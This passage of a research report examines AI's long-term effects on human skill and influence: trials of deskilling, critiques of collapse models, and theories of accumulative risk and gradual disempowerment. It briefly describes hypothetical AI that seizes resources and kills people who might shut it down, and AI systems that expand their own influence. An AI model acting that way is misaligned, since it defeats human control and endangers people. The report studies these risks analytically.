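| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than the simple limit and gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so it makes sense to use both.

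Suppose Anthropic rated 40,000 random conversations a week. At the December 2025 rate of 0.076%, about 30 would have severe potential for reality distortion, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If the rate rose to 0.09%, a cumulative-sum chart would signal the change after about ten weeks, and a three-sigma limit would signal it after about 44.

The normal level has to stay fixed. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, ten releases that are each worse by 0.3 standard deviations may all pass, although the total shift is 3 standard deviations. The figures in the table assume that the results are independent. False alarms become more common when each week's result resembles the last, as happens when a system recovers slowly near a tipping point.

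Monitoring can detect a rise in risk without identifying its cause. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in user-rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. New Claude models may have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

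### Obstacles to longer studies

Comparison groups get harder to maintain as studies get longer. Researchers can withhold their own chatbot from some participants, but can't stop them from using others. If a quarter of the comparison group uses another assistant with the same effect, the measured difference shrinks by a quarter. Observing real users avoids this problem. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*. Without random assignment, however, researchers cannot separate the effects of heavy use from the effects of whatever led people to it.

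Dropout can hide harm if the people it affects most are the first to leave. Suppose an assistant harms 20 users in 100 by one standard deviation each, and half of those 20 quit the study. The average harm among the remaining 90 is 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 among all 100. Missing results had a similar effect with the coding agents, some of which did not finish their runs. Chapados and colleagues found that reports on both complexity and test coverage lowered the share of tests passed by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. When they counted missing results as zero, the drop became 4.0 points and was significant. Researchers should therefore decide how to treat missing results before a study begins, and try to contact people who leave.

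Companies may also replace a model before researchers finish studying it. About 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by November 2026 Chapados and colleagues were already testing Claude Haiku 5.5. Studying features that outlast a particular model would help. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, gave their assistants identical instructions on tone and format and varied only how the assistants responded to a user's views. How readily an assistant agrees, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it prompts users to practise alone will probably remain design choices for years, so a trial of any of them could stay relevant after the model is replaced.

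Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting a pattern across months requires linking one person's conversations over that time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated conversations, which may over-represent problems. Keeping all conversations for longer would create a new risk to users. Li and colleagues recommend consent, limited retention and collecting as little data as possible. A panel of paid volunteers who agree to regular surveys and tests would fit those recommendations better than monitoring everyone, though volunteers may differ from other users.

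Long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on the role a developer claims for a product, so a tool for an isolated task needs less testing than a permanent personal adviser. They do not ask developers to prove before release that a product will cause no long-term harm. Developers could release an adviser while a year-long trial continues, as long as they can still reverse the harms the trial is meant to detect.

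## Loss of human skill: measurements and models

This report has so far assumed that the claims worker's skill declines. Since 2025 researchers have measured how well people work without AI after a period of using it, and most report a loss. "Loss" here covers two ways people can end up less skilled than they would have been without AI. A doctor who could spot a growth last year but misses it now has lost a skill, which researchers call *deskilling*. A pupil whose chatbot does her homework may never have learned the skill, so forgetting would not explain her case.

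### Short trials with learners

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people from an online panel. Participants worked on problems either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Each session took about 15 minutes.

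| Trial (participants) | Solved unaided, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (354) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (667) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (201) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial overstates the harm. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Exclusions removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, so the control group kept mostly its stronger members. In the repeat, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide who stayed. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

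In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. This gap does not show that hints are safe, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and three easy pretest problems did not capture how the groups differed. Participants who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, far more than the control group, although neither had any help.

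A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Giving another group a tutor that offered hints instead of answers removed at least part of the harm. Because the hints were assigned at random, this trial is much better evidence for them than a study without random assignment.

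*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to all of them, with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, the skill a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

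With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the two groups were equally large, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Like the participants in the fractions trial, these engineers chose how to use the AI.

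Each of these trials measures one short effect, so none can show whether a hundred sessions do more harm than one. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect they found lasts even a few hours. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of chess training in which learners who could ask an AI for help on demand still performed worse weeks after the training ended. This is evidence that the loss can last, but it does not show whether the loss grows.

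### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The best evidence on accumulation comes from a county in central China, where *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. Pupils began using AI at different times, so the study could compare each new user's change in scores with the change among pupils who never started. Before the new users started, the two groups' scores were nearly identical and moved in parallel.

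Within six months, users' homework scores rose by 18%, and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. That loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. Their entrance exam scores fell by 24% for high school and 18% for university, and these losses took about two years to reach their full size.

Losses on the two kinds of exam can differ because monthly exams mostly test recent lessons, while entrance exams test several years' work. A constant 20% loss on monthly exams means that pupils keep learning new material less well, so the total they have missed keeps growing. A pupil who starts using AI halfway through the course has learned half the material without it, and should lose only about half as much on the entrance exam.

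By this reasoning, the loss on an entrance exam should never exceed the loss on monthly exams. Yet among pupils with at least two years of AI use, the entrance-exam loss was larger, at 24% against 21% in grade 9 and 18% against 14% in grade 12. This may be because early gaps make later lessons harder to follow. But the entrance-exam estimates are less reliable, because pupils rarely take these exams and the researchers could not check for earlier trends.

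Heavier AI users lost more on monthly exams. Those who reported less than an hour of use a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The losses were concentrated among the established users, about four fifths of the total, who finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got exam results similar to theirs.

Strömberg and colleagues did not assign AI use at random, and they relied on pupils' own reports of when they started using it. Some pupils might have turned to AI when they lost interest in school, which could itself have lowered their scores. This probably explains little of the result, because only five pupils who were not using AI had a comparable fall in scores. The effect is still surprisingly large, since the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a pupil's study week. The researchers suspect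 that pupils also outsourced other schoolwork to AI.

Five months of AI use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by 16% in June 2025. The loss shrank by a similar amount among pupils who had started using AI in October 2022 and continued to use it. Pupils or their teachers seem to have adapted, which is evidence against a runaway collapse in skill.

### Doctors who already had the skill

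In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

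This study is the clearest sign that AI can weaken an established skill. But it was observational, and a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the fall. It also compared only two periods, so it cannot show whether the doctors were still getting worse.

A Norwegian trial looked at what happens after the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after its use:

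| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, but for a different kind of finding.

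Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, so their loss may have been temporary. In the terms used here, recovery would have reversed the loss once the increments stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it did not help them.

The trial could easily have missed a small loss of skill. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones may have improved with ordinary practice, which would mask any harm. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered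 six doctors.

### When tutors help

AI help does not always reduce learning. Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial at Harvard in which highly motivated first-year physics students learned more in less time with a specialised AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In the Chinese county, by contrast, teenagers chose their own tools and mostly used them to get homework done.

Supervision may matter as much as the software's design. Strömberg and colleagues also describe earlier trials of teaching software that did not use generative AI. In India, a program that adapted to each pupil strongly improved their mathematics and Hindi in both the short and long run. In rural China, computer-assisted learning had strong effects only when the people running it followed the protocol and closely monitored how pupils used the technology.

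Meta-analyses have not settled the matter. One widely reported example found that ChatGPT helps students learn, but the journal has since retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

| Study | AI use before the unaided test | Unaided result | Evidence on accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | 6 to 17 points fewer correct | None |
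| Bastani and colleagues | School practice sessions | 17% lower | None |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two coding tasks | 17 points lower | None |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | 6 points lower | None, only two periods |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Several months | No significant change | Suggests recovery, or no loss |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Up to 30 months | 20% lower on monthly exams | Growth for six months, then a plateau |

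### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more alarming conclusion from a mathematical model. H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β through those they delegate. Learning is slow for people with little skill, but ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. In the second, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. γ and δ set the strength of these two motives.

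If K is below 1, this loop has the same two stable end states as Huang and Vishnoi's model, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with full delegation and no skill.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. After 200 steps, average skill was above 0.8 if K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place a critical threshold at about 0.85, where the decline is steepest, and calculate that GPT-4 reached it in March 2023.

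### Where the threshold comes from

In the equations, the state with full skill loses its stability at K = 1, and nothing special happens at 0.85. When skill is close to 1 and delegation close to 0, delegation changes at the rate γ(K − 1) times its current level. This rate is negative for any K below 1, so small amounts of delegation die out. Park and colleagues recognise this and attribute the lower figure to random variation, which pushes some simulated people over the boundary, much as a storm can tip a lake before it reaches the critical load.

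The starting point matters at least as much. With Park and colleagues' standard values of γ = δ = 0.5, delegation grows whenever K − H + D is positive. For example, two groups could use the same AI, with K = 0.9. The first starts with H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, so K − H + D is 0.2, and the group delegates more and more until its skill is gone. The second starts with H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, so K − H + D is −0.03, and the group delegates less and moves to full skill.

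The switch occurs at a K of about 0.75 when the printed equations are solved from the first starting point, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, and above 0.95 when they are solved from the second. The simulation also includes occasional AI failures and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, neither of which appears in the equations. The figure of 0.85 therefore describes a particular simulated population, and a regulator could not use it as a limit on AI capability.

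K is also hard to estimate from benchmark scores. Park and colleagues divide an AI's score by an expert's on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, then average the results. GPT-4 gets 0.86, which is above the supposed threshold, but a less generous estimate of its bar-exam result lowers the average to 0.83, which is below it. Test scores are also a poor measure of how much of a job someone can hand over to an AI.

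The model implies that better AI should do more harm. K rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 between 2023 and 2025, by Park and colleagues' measure. But over roughly the same period, the loss from five months of AI use in the Chinese schools fell by about a third. The pupils there used other AI models, but those were improving too.

### What the data can support

Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate β separately in four fields: education, colonoscopy, navigation with GPS, and flying. Each field supplies a single decline over a single period, and the formula is

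β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For colonoscopy, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a decay rate of 0.02 per week. The formula has only one free parameter, so it can always match a single data point exactly. It also omits the learning term and describes only exponential decay, so the match is not evidence for two stable states or a threshold.

Some of the declines are doubtful too. Park and colleagues spread Bastani's 17% over four sessions, whereas Strömberg and colleagues describe it as an effect within one 90-minute session, which would make β four times as large. The 17% is also a gap between two groups of learners, so it may not involve any forgetting. For flying, the model treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, although a pilot who just misses the pass mark has not lost all skill. The 30% decline for GPS users comes from a correlation, which cannot by itself give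 the size of a loss.

A further test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 94.6% of the variation. Two simpler models fit slightly better but have more parameters. BIC, which penalises extra parameters, is 521 for the model and 541 and 547 for the other two (lower is better).

That comparison counts only three parameters for the model, but an equation of this kind also needs a starting level for each country, since Indonesia and Finland did not begin with the same scores. Counting 15 starting levels would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, and put the model last. Almost all of these scores also predate ChatGPT.

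Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports at most the decay rates, and call the threshold a hypothesis.

### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues' most worrying claim is that lost skill is practically impossible to regain, but their own equation gives a very different recovery time from the one they report. They put it at roughly 1/(αε), which is 2,000 steps with their values, and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

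If people stop delegating, D = 0 and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Separating the variables and integrating from H = 0 gives the time needed to reach a skill of H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, reaching half of full skill takes ln(102)/(1.01α) ≈ 4.58/α steps, or 92 steps when α = 0.05. Each gain speeds up the next, and at first H + ε doubles about every 14 steps. The estimate of 2,000 steps is too high because it assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start.

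Park and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis agrees with the shorter figure. It reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps, and the formula gives 77.7 for someone who starts with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

Losing and regaining skill take about equally long in this model. Skill falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in 98 steps under full delegation and takes 113 steps to return to 0.95 once delegation stops. If the loss took ten years, recovery would take less than twelve years.

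This assumes that people stop delegating. If they remain free to choose, they stay in the state without skill because it is stable, so the habit of delegating is the part that is hard to reverse in the model. The equations exaggerate how hard the habit is to break. Full delegation remains stable even at K = 0, which means that people would keep handing all their work to a useless AI because everyone else did.

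In another respect, the model may be too optimistic, because skill regrows exponentially from almost any remnant. Even if ε were one in a million, half of the skill would return in 13.8/α, only three times as long. A profession that had lost its teachers, manuals and experienced staff might do much worse.

The simulated remedies are weaker than they sound. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability", but this leaves skill at only 0.31 instead of 0.16. Requiring 40% leaves it at 0.53. These figures also depend on the same uncertain parameters. Regular practice is still a sensible precaution, and US aviation authorities already recommend more manual flying.

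Delegation could also free time for other skills. When Park and colleagues add a second skill to their model and assume that people spend all the time they save on it, total skill ends slightly higher than before, but this benefit disappears once AI is good at both skills.

### Adding the data that AI learns from

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, extend the loop to AI training. People with less skill write worse material, AI models learn from it, and their output fills more of the next training set. The model follows human ability H, data quality Q and AI capability M:

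dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

Here u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI. A is the amount of AI-generated content, and S is the contamination it causes in training data. Both are proportional to uM. The r terms stand for outside help such as education, data curation and research.

Wu and colleagues argue that the system switches from growth to degeneration when u passes a critical value. The equations don't support this. With u fixed, they are linear and have exactly one steady state for any u above zero. Human ability settles at

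(a(1 − u) + r_H) / (bu)

whatever happens to the other two quantities. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, this is 4 at u = 0.2, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8. The equations for Q and M also return to their steady state after any disturbance, for every u above zero, so there is no point at which it becomes unstable.

Wu and colleagues place the critical value where the curve for data quality changes most sharply. By their formulas, the curve is steepest and bends most at the lowest u on the graph, so the critical value would depend on where the graph begins. The model also lacks a complete feedback loop, because AI capability does not appear in the equation for human ability. If people delegated more to AI as it improved, as they do in Park and colleagues' model, there might be a real threshold.

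Wu and colleagues describe their model as conceptual. It is useful because it proposes how lost skill might harm even people who never delegate, by lowering the quality of what everyone reads and what later AI models learn from. Wu and colleagues also make testable predictions, such as a less varied vocabulary in human writing. AI models have kept improving as their use has spread, so any damage of this kind has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources.

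### Separating decline, plateau and collapse

A single test after a period of AI use fits all three patterns. Even repeated tests can mislead, since the claims worker's plateau and collapse were identical until she crossed the threshold. Researchers could learn more by changing people's use and then letting them choose again:

| What researchers do | Steady decline | Plateau | Collapse with two stable states |
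|---|---|---|---|
| Hold AI use constant and test monthly | The same loss every month | Smaller losses, then none | A slow loss, or none, that may suddenly speed up |
| Assign light or heavy use for some months, then allow free choice | The gap between groups remains | The groups converge | The groups can move apart |
| Require a long break, then allow free choice | The decline resumes | Skill returns to the same plateau | Skill can stay high |

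The second experiment seems the most useful, because it tests for path dependence without waiting for anyone's skill to collapse. It needs groups that start on both sides of the suspected boundary, because two groups that start on the same side would converge, as they would with a plateau.

A study of moderate size could distinguish a steady decline in skill from a plateau. If the loss is 0.3 standard deviations after six months, a steady decline would bring it to 0.6 after a year, while a plateau would leave it at 0.3. If people's scores at six and twelve months have a correlation of 0.8, about 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the further loss of 0.3.

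Researchers should also look at how skill is distributed across the population. The simulated average of 0.59 at K = 0.85 could come from a population in which everyone has lost some skill, or from one in which about six people in ten have kept nearly all of it and the rest have almost none, and the two cases would need different remedies. The Chinese records might already help to distinguish them, because they contain monthly scores for pupils who outsource their homework and pupils who don't. If pupils between these groups tend to drift towards one or the other, that would support two stable states, but if they mostly stay where they are, lasting differences between pupils are a simpler explanation.

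Tests of unassisted skill have to exclude AI, which is getting harder to guarantee. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce limits on AI use. Two users can produce the same work there even if one practises with AI and the other has AI do the practice. Yao compared the users' Codeforces records with entry to two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit users who practise with AI and exclude those who have it do the practice for them. An employer who judges staff only by their assisted work would not see this difference until the assistant was unavailable.

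## Gradual loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures

An insurer whose staff can no longer settle claims without AI still answers to its shareholders, its customers, a regulator and the law. Any of these could make it train people again. Some researchers fear that AI will gradually weaken this wider control too, until people cannot change course even if they want to. If this loss of control were permanent, it could be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

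### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh takes this as the conventional view and calls it the *decisive* hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips, which seizes the world's resources to make more of them and kills the people who might switch it off.

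Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Ordinary AI systems are enough to cause this, without superintelligence, because each damages one part of society, such as the news or the job market, and damage to one part makes the others more fragile. The models that combine gradual wear with shocks have the same structure, in which a worn system fails under a shock that a new one would survive.

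The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than this distinction. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, whom Kasirzadeh treats as a leading voice of the decisive view, described a scenario in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's core values over a long period. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano similarly argued that machine learning could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by making it easier to get what we can measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. Christiano also described AI systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

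### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids and communications. Surveillance is so pervasive that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

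An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a trigger, so a historian could date the catastrophe almost to the day. Her view is therefore closer to Ord's than the two definitions suggest, and they differ mainly about what made the event catastrophic. Earlier erosion deserves most of the blame only if a healthy society would probably have survived the same attack. This is hard to judge because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so a smaller trigger would have made her point better.

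She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse could be global but not why it would be permanent. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, even if health systems came out weaker.

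Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more useful than a simple one. She calls for monitoring and simulations but does not specify where the thresholds lie. Warning signs can mislead even in a lake with one pollutant, so her reply supports research into the hypothesis more than any estimate of the risk.

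Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. If AI risk builds up in the same way, small accidents may not provide a warning. The danger also would not necessarily end if AI stopped improving, because people could keep spreading existing systems through fragile institutions.

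Vredenburgh also doubts that it would help to adopt a rule of precaution, under which decision-makers avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Installing one more AI system in one more hospital adds almost no risk, so the rule permits it, but the same rule might forbid all such decisions taken together. The rule does not specify whether to judge them singly or as a group. She suggests developing something for AI similar to the stress tests that central banks came to rely on after the 2008 crisis, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

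### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that needs no trigger. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
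3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue them more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes further losses in the others more likely.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

Humans can gradually lose influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI seeking power. It is enough that companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI because it works better or costs less.

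Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. This pay gives people a reason to produce goods and services and the money to buy them. If AI does most of the work, most income will by default no longer go to workers. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to faster rivals, and employing people involves taxes and labour rules that do not apply to AI. People who expect automation also have less reason to train, which makes them easier to replace. In a simplified model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

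States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, and that even dictators depend on security forces who might refuse an order. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend and draft laws.

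The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a state depends less on its people. Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, however, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

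Culture has depended on people to hold and pass on ideas, customs and beliefs, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could then take on the same personality. The example is limited, because people spread the posts and little harm came of it.

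These systems can also weaken one another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their wages, it would protect their incomes, but citizens who once funded the state would depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because keeping the economy fair would then require the government to stay fair.

The number of linked systems also matters. In the earlier example of two organisations that weaken each other, damage levelled off at 50 points in each. If a third joins on the same terms, each organisation takes on new damage every day equal to 1% of the other two's combined damage. This cancels the 2% daily recovery, so damage in each keeps rising by half a point a day.

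| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems that cause separate harms | Replacement of people in most roles |
| Trigger | The AI's own actions | A shock to a weakened society | None needed |
| How it looks beforehand | Possibly normal | Repeated crises and partial recoveries | Possibly prosperous |
| End state | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Collapse | Institutions that no longer respond to people |

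*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining influence, so automation alone is not enough. If voters could take back a function from AI ten years later without undue difficulty, they would have made a mistake they could still correct.

### Hiring of young workers

Evidence published in 2026 is mixed on whether AI is already reducing demand for human work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports no discernible fall in total headcount.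 Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

The French pattern is consistent with employers having begun to invest less in people. A company that expects AI to do an analyst's job in five years has little reason to train a new analyst today, but it may keep the ones it has. An ordinary slowdown produces much the same pattern, because companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Checking whether the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs persists once overall hiring picks up would better distinguish the two explanations.

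None of these studies measures influence. If older workers took over the tasks of the young, labour's share of income might not change. People can also keep political influence without earning wages. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their influence does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

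### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the ways societies fight back. He says both include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it. Examples of workers fighting back include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.

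Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so resistance can start long before machines replace most workers. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely, because he expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party controls its economy more tightly.

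His criticism that the accounts contain only reinforcing feedback is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she assumes that society's capacity to correct itself declines as damage grows. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect AI surveillance to make both less effective. The disagreement is about whether recovery gets stronger or weaker as damage increases. In the example with three organisations, damage levels off at 50 points if resistance raises daily recovery from 2% to 3%, but accelerates if recovery falls below 2%.

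Events soon after Jedlička's paper appeared in August 2026 gave his argument some support. In September the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. In November's midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

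The campaign issues also bear on Vredenburgh's worry about accidents. Job losses and higher electricity bills are ongoing harms, so voters can object to AI without waiting for one dramatic failure. But they may overlook harms that are less noticeable than a monthly bill, such as losing influence over the government.

Resistance in 2026 is also an easy test, because public schools face less competition than companies do, most adults still have jobs, and governments still need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues would expect resistance to work now and become harder later. They also warn that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind countries that do not. In that case, different national paths would help only if the more cautious countries could keep up.

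Jedlička's historical examples make a smooth decline in human influence less plausible, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed much as described for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

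### Would AI that serves its users protect them?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, which assumes that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want. Wages might disappear, but people who owned companies, land and computers would still receive income from them. Their AI advisers could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. With money to spend, people would remain the main audience for culture and could avoid works that harmed them. Political leaders could ask a truthful AI where their policies were heading. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might be able to agree to change course.

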